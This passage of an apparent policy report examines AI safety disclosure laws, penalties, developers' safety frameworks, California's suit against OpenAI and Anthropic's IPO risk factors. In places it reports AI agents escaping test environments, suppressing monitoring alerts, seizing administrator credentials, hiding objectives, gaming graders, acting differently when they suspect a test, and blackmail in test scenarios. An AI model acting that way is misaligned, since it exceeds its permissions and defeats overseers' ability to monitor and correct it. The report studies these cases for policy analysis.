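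The mining case is a reason for rule-makers to put safety facts into a document that directors already sign and investors already read. It is weaker evidence about unlisted companies, which have no public share price to protect. Mining companies also largely knew how to prevent injuries and could count them afterwards, an advantage that many other companies lack.

### How companies comply without improving

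In *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting*, Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2019) review research on rules that make companies report on their social and environmental conduct. They expect such rules to change companies' behaviour, whether or not legislators intend it, because investors and others react to the reports or because managers expect them to. They also warn of unintended consequences and call parts of their own analysis speculative.

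The quality of reporting is one reason for their caution. They cite figures showing that 83% of SEC-registered companies put some sustainability information in their filings, but about half of all registered companies provide fairly generic statements. Almost any company can truthfully say "We take safety seriously", so the statement gives an investor no reason to prefer one company to another.

Disclosure fails even earlier when the information is inaccurate. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the US Food and Drug Administration checked a random sample of foods in 1994, the labels on 48% of the products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels, so companies had little reason to fear penalties for exaggerating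 vitamin content.

Even accurate information can be useless if there is too much of it. Shen and colleagues report that US home loans come with 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and do little to stop predatory lending. Each form may have seemed reasonable to the legislators who added it, but together they make it hard for borrowers to find the warning they most need.

Disclosure can also distort the measurements. Jin and Leslie found that once restaurants had to display their hygiene grades, inspectors became more likely to award scores just above the cut-off for a better grade. A restaurant could therefore move up a grade without improving its hygiene.

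Another way to comply is to move the problem to a company that the rule doesn't cover. If a listed company owns one mine with eight serious injuries a year and another with two, selling the first to a private owner cuts its reported injuries by 80%, even if the same number of miners get hurt. The mining study checked for such sales, and other studies of disclosure need a similar check. Tomar has studied greenhouse-gas reporting in the United States, as have Yang, Muller and Liang. Downar and co-authors have studied it in Britain, and Chen, Hung and Wang have studied China's social-responsibility reporting mandate. If such a study reports that emissions fell, readers should check whether they rose at companies or plants outside the rule.

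A US law requiring labels to declare sesame as an allergen made some products worse for the people it was meant to protect. After the change, food makers listed sesame in more products, and some added it to foods that had not contained it before. Shen and colleagues explain that a company is less likely to be penalised for declaring too much sesame than for declaring too little.

Suppose a bakery would have to spend $200,000 a year to keep stray sesame out of its plain bread. It could instead save $195,000 by adding $5,000 of sesame flour and declaring it on the label. The label would be accurate and people with a sesame allergy could understand it, but they would have less bread to choose from. The legislators could have foreseen this by asking what the cheapest legal response would be.

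### What is different about AI developers

Shen and colleagues identify three fallacies in rules that make AI developers disclose their training data. In each case, the rule falls short of what legislators hope it will do.

One problem with disclosure rules is the specification gap, where the facts a rule requires don't serve its stated goal. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems, including whether it contains copyrighted material. But an author who wants to know whether a developer used her book needs a way to search the data for it, and neither California nor the EU requires developers to provide one.

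The enforcement gap exists because nobody makes sure that developers publish the required facts and that those facts are true. California's AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the state's general unfair competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. But a developer that admits to using copyrighted books gives their authors evidence for a lawsuit. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was 600,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation. The EU's AI Act can make failing to disclose more expensive, with fines of up to 3% of a large developer's worldwide turnover for breaking some of its transparency rules.

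Outsiders also can't check most claims about training data by studying the finished model. A model may have learned from a text that it never repeats, and it can reproduce word for word a passage that was not in its training data. An inspector would therefore need access to the data itself and technical skills that few agencies have.

The third fallacy, the impact gap, concerns what happens after a developer publishes accurate information. Most readers can't interpret a list of thousands of data sources. Those who can may have no better option, because many developers train on as much of the internet as they can get. A developer can also relabel or reprocess sensitive data, or describe it vaguely, as "publicly available online content" for example, instead of using less of it. Shen and colleagues hope that journalists, academics and nonprofits will interpret the disclosures for everyone else,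 as community groups did with the mortgage data.

Their argument rests on the wording of the laws and on comparisons with other industries, and they don't measure whether any developer changed its conduct. The gaps may also be narrower for other kinds of information. If a developer publishes the result of a hacking test, for example, outsiders with access to the same model and tasks can repeat it. To check a claim about how many staff work on safety or why the company delayed a release, they would need internal records. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes from consumer products and energy that governments should use companies' expertise but have somebody independent verify their safety claims.

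### A checklist for predicting a real effect

These questions draw on the cases above and on the conditions for success in Fung and colleagues' policy brief. A rule is unlikely to have much effect if its designer can't answer each question specifically.

1. **What should change, and who can count it?** Injuries are a better target than safety policies, because outsiders can count them before and after the rule.
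2. **Who checks the information?** The expected penalty for a false or missing report has to exceed what the company gains by hiding the truth.
3. **Who will read it, and where do they already look?** If the intended readers are investors, a financial report is a better place than a specialist website.
4. **What can those readers do?** They need money, orders, votes or legal rights to withhold or use, and a better company to turn to if they plan to leave.
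5. **Will the company's decision-makers feel it?** The loss they expect, including damage to their own reputations, has to outweigh the cost of improving.
6. **What is the cheapest way to comply?** The designer should put a price on relabelling, vague wording, selling the dangerous part of the business and any equivalent of adding sesame.
7. **Can the company improve in time?** Car makers, for instance, often can't change a design for two or three years.
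8. **Could publication itself do harm?** Facts about a company's capabilities may speed up a race with its rivals.
9. **Is it acceptable if some companies don't improve?** The US Congress banned leaded petrol instead of labelling it, because labels would have left children in some places breathing more lead than others.

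## Safety disclosure laws for AI developers and how developers responded

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make frontier developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and the EU has its own rules for the largest models. The AI laws require each developer to write, publish and follow its own safety rules. This is a less definite requirement than the one in the US mining law, which made companies report violations that government inspectors had already recorded.

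### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (San Francisco Standard, 2025) reports that these three companies lobbied against the bill, saying they preferred uniform federal rules, while Anthropic supported it.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A covered developer counts as "large", and has much heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

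The computing total includes later training. If a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model's first training run and another 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, neither stage crosses the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ does. The revenue threshold applies with a delay, so a start-up whose revenue jumps from $50 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 has only the lighter duties until the end of 2027.

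The table shows the main duties of a large developer.

| What it must provide | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Review it every year, and publish important changes with reasons within 30 days | The public |
| A summary of a model's risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | No later than the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
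| A summary of risks from using models inside the company | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| A report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | The same office |
| A warning of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | The police or another suitable authority |

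Smaller developers above the computing threshold must also report incidents, but they only have to publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses.

A developer that keeps a new model inside the company doesn't have to publish a report on it, even if the model is helping to build its successor. The emergency office receives the quarterly summary, but the public can't demand a copy. Incident reports are confidential too. From 2027, the office will send legislators and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals, so investors still won't learn which developers had the incidents.

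### Would the Hugging Face attack count?

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

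Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm: an injury or death after someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), an injury or death after a loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Nobody has reported such harm from the July attack on Hugging Face.

The fourth kind, which doesn't require an injury, covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, not a deception test, so this exception might not apply. But OpenAI could argue that the agents broke out without deceiving anyone, or that the attack didn't show a higher risk of catastrophe.

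CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) leaves out this fourth kind when it describes the law's high bar for reporting, but the bar is high even with the fourth kind included. Advocates of stricter rules want the state to lower the bar so that the law clearly covers attacks like the one in July.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It differs from California's law mainly by setting a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creating an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.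 Illinois's SB 315 also combines transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, and developers that sign it take on duties much like those under California's law.

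| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the heaviest duties | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million of revenue | The same revenue threshold | More than 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who can check compliance | The Attorney General, but the law requires no audit | The new office and the Attorney General | The Commission, which can demand documents and test the model |
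| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### How large the penalties are

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, California's maximum penalty equals just under eight minutes of revenue, and New York's $3 million equals about 23 minutes. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, or an hour and 18 minutes of revenue.

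In the testing example from the first section, a developer saves $60 million by skipping tests. To cancel that saving, California would have to prove 60 violations and win the maximum of $1 million for each. A developer that missed four quarterly summaries, hid two incidents and broke its framework once would face at most $7 million if each breach counted as one violation. The law doesn't define a single violation, so the total could be larger if a court counted a continuing breach many times.

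The EU's maximum fine can be far larger, but it depends on timing, because the 3% applies to turnover in the preceding financial year and Anthropic's revenue is growing fast. Anthropic took in roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If no quarter of 2025 was higher, its 2025 turnover was below $19 billion. The table counts back from the year of the fine and assumes that quarterly revenue stays at its third-quarter level from then on.

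| Year of the fine | Turnover that counts | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Less than $19 billion | Less than $570 million |
| 2027 | About $50 billion | About $1.5 billion |
| 2028 | About $68 billion | About $2 billion |

If the Commission made its decision a year later, the maximum fine for the same conduct could therefore more than double. Even the lowest of these maximum fines could outweigh the $60 million saving if the developer thought it had a fair chance of paying it. All of them would be smaller than the $18.3 billion that a six-month delay might cost Anthropic.

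### Disputes over rules that companies wrote themselves

SB 53 also penalises large developers that break their own safety frameworks. This gives voluntary promises legal force, but developers write those promises themselves, and disputes so far have been about the wording.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and treated it as having high hacking capability. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) for any model at that level. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It said that the framework was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to test. Two outside readers, Zvi Mowshowitz and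 the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

The law excuses a misleading statement about compliance if it was reasonable and the developer made it in good faith, but it has no such exception for breaking the framework itself. OpenAI's sincere reading would therefore not protect it if a court preferred the other reading. Only the Attorney General can bring the case, and a court would first have to establish which document bound OpenAI in February, because the company also has a Frontier Governance Framework.

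Google's dispute is about when an updated model counts as a new one. On February 12, it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new risk evaluations for any update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the old evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on this newer model, which is plausible but not proven. SB 53 requires a report for a "substantially modified" model, but lets each developer explain in its framework how it decides which models qualify.

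xAI set itself a clear numerical limit and then, as described earlier, argued that it didn't cover a coding model. That happened in 2025, before the law took effect. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% on the same test, just inside the 50% limit. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but the comparison makes sense only if it is the rate of lying.) If the test had 1,000 questions, chance alone could move such a score by about three points either way, so xAI couldn't be confident that the model's true rate was below 50%. A better rule would require the whole margin of error to fall below the limit.

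Anthropic's response shows the law's incentives most clearly. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. By Gallagher's account, the compliance framework defines levels of risk but doesn't bind Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level. A defender could answer that the law doesn't require more, and that a company that made its most ambitious promises legally binding would take on a risk its rivals avoid. That explains Anthropic's choice, but the state still can't enforce the more detailed promises. These accounts come from an organisation that campaigns for stricter rules, and anyone bringing a case would need to compare them with the frameworks as they stood on each release date.

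### Applying the checklist

The first questions on the checklist for disclosure rules are what should change and who can count it. SB 53 does not specify an amount of testing or a number of incidents that should rise or fall, so a developer can comply with a framework that promises 40 days of outside testing or one that promises none.

SB 53 also leaves most detection of violations to chance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, points out that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's own whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Other employees who notice a breach have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

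Under SB 53, developers publish their frameworks on their own websites, where the likely readers are researchers, journalists and officials, not the customers or investors who could withhold money. The mining law seems to have worked because it moved the facts into a report that investors already read, which SB 53 does not do. The public summary can also appear on the day a model is released, too late for readers to ask for more tests beforehand.

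SB 53 does better at reaching decision-makers inside the company. Large developers must let covered employees report dangers anonymously and share those reports, along with the company's responses, with officers and directors at least every quarter. Directors who have received repeated warnings about a fault can't easily claim ignorance after an accident. This may influence conduct more than the $1 million penalty does, but outsiders will struggle to measure the effect because the reports are internal.

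The easiest way to comply is to write a vague framework. A developer can also weaken a specific one, provided that it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The confidential reports reduce the danger that disclosure will help rivals or hackers. But the final question on the checklist, whether it is acceptable for some companies not to improve, is the hardest one to resolve for this law. If one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, better conduct by the others would not be enough.

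### Public scores

Outside groups can make the documents more useful by comparing them. The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades companies on their safety practices. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from academic researchers, scores developers on what they disclose about how their models are built and used. Other researchers have scored how well companies kept the voluntary promises they made to the White House in 2023.

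A fair comparison of a developer's index scores across two years would use the same criteria for both. Suppose a developer meets 6 of an index's 10 criteria. For the next edition, the researchers replace five of the criteria it met with five harder ones, and it meets two of those. If it also meets one old criterion that it previously missed, its score falls from 60% to 40% even though it has become more open. Even when the criteria stay the same, a rising score doesn't prove that the index caused the improvement. To test that, researchers could announce half of their criteria in advance and keep the other half secret. If companies improved only on the announced half, they were probably responding to the index.

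Another problem with scoring voluntary promises is that a company that keeps a promise without showing it publicly looks the same as one that breaks it. This matters most for security, because a developer that published every detail of how it protects its model weights might score well but make the weights easier to steal.

The Midas Project, which tracks developers' safety policies, asked Google about Deep Think, and Google then disclosed that it had run additional tests. This is the clearest example of scrutiny drawing out information, but it is a modest one, because it doesn't show that the question led Google to do any extra testing.

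### California's case against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tests models, and that its testing was a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers or disturbs a whole community. News reports of the suit mention no claim under SB 53.

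The state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem all the major labs have found. The company also says it found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. No court has ruled on these claims.

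Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. If it instead counted each person who had read a misleading statement, and a million people had, each entity would owe $2.5 billion. Penalties under SB 53 could in principle be higher per incident. If all 80 incidents had been reportable and OpenAI had reported none, the maximum would have been $80 million.

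The other remedies could matter more. Bonta has asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that the case might also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side has to hand over evidence before a trial. An early settlement could prevent this.

Bonta's office says it doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times. Either way, the state needed a subpoena nine months after its reporting law, SB 53, took effect, which suggests that the law had not given it the facts it wanted.

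The suit may also make developers more cautious about what they publish. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's own findings that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. If OpenAI had not published those findings, the state would have had less to cite. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to publish the same kinds of findings, so that candid developers don't stand out. They could also lower penalties for developers that report promptly.

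### Evidence for later rules, or a contest to write the weakest?

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends SB 53 as a first step. Legislators who act too early may fix bad rules in place, while those who wait may leave the public unprotected. A law that makes developers explain their practices gives the state evidence for writing better rules later. The approach trusts companies to design their own safeguards, because they have most of the expertise, and relies on government to verify what they claim. The American Enterprise Institute similarly considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. (Some contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and California's emergency office, so several of them now work for organisations that the law affects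 or that administer it.)

The argument depends on what evidence the law produces. The events behind California's latest proposals became public mainly through OpenAI's own announcements and, later, Bonta's investigation. The emergency office may have received useful reports in confidence, but outsiders can't tell. A law meant to collect evidence should cover near misses, because legislators can learn from them before anyone is hurt. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that have already caused death, injury or catastrophe. Ziosi accepts that California must ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents and must build its ability to assess models.

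Gallagher is more pessimistic and argues that rules companies write for themselves will converge on the weakest. Companies do have an incentive to write weak rules, but SB 53's penalty is too small to be the main reason. Suppose a strict framework gives a developer a 10% chance of one violation a year, and a vague framework a 1% chance. At $1 million per violation, the strict framework costs an extra $90,000 a year in expected penalties, which is negligible for a frontier developer. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity, or a wish to change policy freely, is a more likely reason for a vague framework.

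By the same calculation, raising the penalty to $1 billion per violation would make the strict framework cost an extra $90 million a year, giving the developer a strong reason to choose the vague one. Higher penalties for breaking a framework therefore need to come with minimum standards for what the framework contains.

The evidence of convergence is weaker than the argument for it. Anthropic put less into its legal document than into its voluntary one, and it dropped its pledge to pause. But xAI went from a draft full of placeholders to a framework with a numerical limit. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Gallagher cites. The least careful developers may be committing to more and the most careful ones to less. A researcher could test this by counting how many thresholds in each year's frameworks require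 the company to take a specific action.

Gallagher, who wants outsiders to set the standards, points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in which the government chooses the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop the tests. Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie report who has since joined OpenAI, thinks the technology is changing too fast for officials to write the best standards. The two positions overlap, because Hadfield and Clark's proposal would leave the technical work to specialists without letting a developer write its own test.

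### California's next proposals

In November 2026, California published recommendations close to that proposal, and Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on them. The state would set baseline standards, and licensed organisations would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

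Several of the recommendations would restore provisions that legislators cut from SB 53 to satisfy its opponents. The table compares the cuts listed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) with the recommendations in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

| | What legislators did in 2025 | What the state proposed in 2026 |
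|---|---|---|
| Audits | Dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 | Tests by licensed auditors |
| Incidents | Limited some categories to cases of actual harm | Report more kinds of incident, and critical ones within 48 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Removed protection for contractors | Protect contractors and former employees |
| Models used internally | Made risk assessments confidential | Disclose how much computing goes to automating AI development |

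The last proposal would give outsiders a measure of scaling as well as safety, though it would need a strict definition of "automating". Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would also gain the power to limit the use of AI to build better AI.

Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. The recommendations are therefore that the state consider assigning auditors itself and revoke the licences of any that lose their independence.

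Officials could also order a developer to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime. Such an order could cost a developer far more than $1 million, so the threat of one might change developers' conduct even if the state never issued one. The threat could also make developers more reluctant to report a danger, which is another reason to have independent auditors.

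None of this is law yet, and legislators can't introduce bills until December 7. Newsom has already signed two related laws, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other setting up a state registry of AI auditors.

### The White House accord and federal law

The federal government has relied on promises instead. On September 29, 2026, leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The accord also provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary and carries no penalty, so its effect depends on whether the auditors publish anything that customers, investors or officials can use. It was signed after the pauses of July and August, so it can't have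 caused them.

Federal law could also weaken the state rules. In March, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks. SB 53 does not apply where a valid federal law overrides it. Developers can also challenge disclosure rules in court. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, California's law on training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". SB 53 may be less exposed to that objection because it lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

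A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. Bonta's suit treats OpenAI's public assurances about safety as deceptive business practices. If he wins, a company that signs an accord and ignores it could face a similar claim. Its lawyers would then have a reason to check that it keeps its commitments or to limit what it promises.

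## Risk disclosure to investors: prospectuses and annual reports

Securities law requires AI developers to describe risks to their shareholders' returns, while California's safety law requires them to describe how their models might harm the public. A false description under securities law can cost a developer far more than California's $1 million per violation. But a developer could fully comply with securities law by describing a danger accurately, without acting to reduce it.

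### What securities law penalises

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a registration statement with the SEC. Most of it is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, finances and risk factors (things that could harm the company). Once the shares trade, the company also files annual and quarterly reports.

Prospectuses and annual reports mainly have to cover material facts. Under a 1976 Supreme Court ruling, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Courts consider both the probability and the size of an event that may never happen, so even a small chance of a ruinous accident can be material. Harm to third parties is material only if someone can make the company pay for it or if it threatens something else investors value, such as the company's reputation.

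The rules are strictest for the registration statement. If it misstates a material fact or leaves out one it had to include, people who bought shares in the offering can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Suppose Anthropic had made a false statement there about its safeguards, and its shares had fallen from the $83 offer price to $70 by the time investors sued. They could claim up to $13 a share, or $12.7 billion for all 980 million shares sold. Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that something else had lowered the price.

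If Anthropic had instead described its weak safeguards accurately, and an accident then brought the shares down to $70, the buyers would have no such claim. A long list of warnings therefore protects the company that issues it. If one more page of warnings cuts the chance of a $12.7 billion claim by one in a million, that page is worth about $12,700 to Anthropic, whether or not anyone reads it.

A warning protects a company less if it describes something that has already happened as a possibility. A federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook on that ground in 2023. For annual reports, investors generally have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. A 1995 law also protects listed companies' forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but it doesn't cover initial public offerings.

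Private companies are exempt from most of these duties. OpenAI must not defraud the investors who buy its shares, but it doesn't have to publish a prospectus or an annual report. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. They showed an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion. Outsiders can learn from such accounts how fast OpenAI spends money, but not what its managers think could go wrong with its models.

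### How long Anthropic's warnings were

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. Reuters and other outlets saw a version that circulated among investors in September, and Anthropic filed the public version on October 26. Some of the most quoted passages come from the draft, so anyone citing them should check that they are also in the public version.

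| Document | Total pages | Pages on risk factors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's circulated draft | 261 (main body) | About 80 | 31% |
| Anthropic's public filing | 335 | 93 | 28% |
| SpaceX's prospectus | 277 | About 38 | 14% |

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company whose machines are not generally seen as a threat to humanity, had 50,400. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies public offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before going public. The length of Anthropic's section is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous its models are.

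### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in its public S-1 filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the company acknowledged this concern exists even "within our organization". But "could" is consistent with a one-in-a-million chance as well as with the 10% to 25% chance that, according to Nolan, Amodei has given of AI destroying humanity. thezvi complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most problems of controlling its models as ordinary ones.

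The most informative passages on loss of control add detail about the break-ins involving four Claude models during hacking tests. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic told investors that an outside testing partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet, and that the sessions involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. One early model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks, but this offers limited reassurance because it had also concluded that the models were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

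Press accounts conflict over what Anthropic's IPO filing says about blackmail. Mills reports that Anthropic said AI models, including its own, had already shown behaviour resembling blackmail. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the warning concerned future systems. The wording matters because of the rule against presenting risks that have already materialised as hypothetical, and in 2025 Anthropic published tests in which Claude resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario.

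Anthropic also disclosed limits to its safety tests. In the draft, it wrote that models' possible awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In the public filing, it said that models had become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". It added that AI systems had tried to interfere with how they were graded, and that its monitoring didn't cover every use of its models.

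Anthropic's technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 gives a figure for this problem, which cheema (2026) cites in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If the model misbehaved in none of that 43% and in 2% of the rest, the average would be 1.1%, but users who gave it no reason to suspect a test would see it misbehave 2% of the time.

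### Safety against growth

Anthropic conceded that its models' abilities could "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It also gave investors commercial reasons why it might let that happen. According to Hindustan Times, the draft said that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. thezvi reads the public filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI.

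NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee that it will get them right. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of "Company Purpose" in the preliminary prospectus, and quotes Anthropic's statement that it "cannot assure you" of achieving that purpose.

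The draft called safety work "resource-intensive" but contained no figure for what Anthropic spends on it, and Nolan, Mills and thezvi don't report one from the public filing either. Outsiders can only guess roughly. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, about two-thirds of it on training, research and internal use. If 6% of that two-thirds went to safety, the same share as for research computing in Anthropic's sample week in July, safety computing cost about $360 million, or 2.2% of revenue. This estimate leaves out salaries and assumes that the sample week was typical. An audited quarterly figure would at least let investors see whether safety spending kept up with growth.

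A researcher could also compare the earlier drafts to see which warnings Anthropic added, softened or removed. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that SEC procedures require a company to make every confidential draft public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

### AI in annual reports

Most US companies that write about AI risk in their annual reports use AI rather than build frontier models. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often, and many statements were generic or had no detail on how the company was reducing the risk.

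Investors learn little about a company from a risk statement that would be just as true of another company. "Our use of AI could harm our reputation" is that general, while Anthropic's account of the stolen administrator access is specific to Anthropic. The rise from 4% to 43% doesn't show that companies became more careful, because many had only just started to use AI, and their lawyers could draw on what competitors had written.

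The SEC's best-known AI cases involve companies that exaggerated what their technology did, often called AI-washing. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $225,000 and $175,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025, the SEC brought a case against Presto Automation, a listed company, for overstating how far its AI could take restaurant orders without human help. It did not fine the company. Three months later, the SEC sued Albert Saniger, who had raised more than $42 million as founder of Nate, a privately held company with a shopping app. It alleged that workers were manually completing purchases that he said AI was making.

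These cases depended on facts that an investigator could check, such as whether a person or a machine took the order. A developer could face a similar case if it claimed 30 days of outside testing and allowed three, but a general claim to take safety seriously would be much harder to pursue. The penalties in the advisers' cases would be tiny for a frontier developer, so private lawsuits are the larger threat.

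### Did investors demand a discount?

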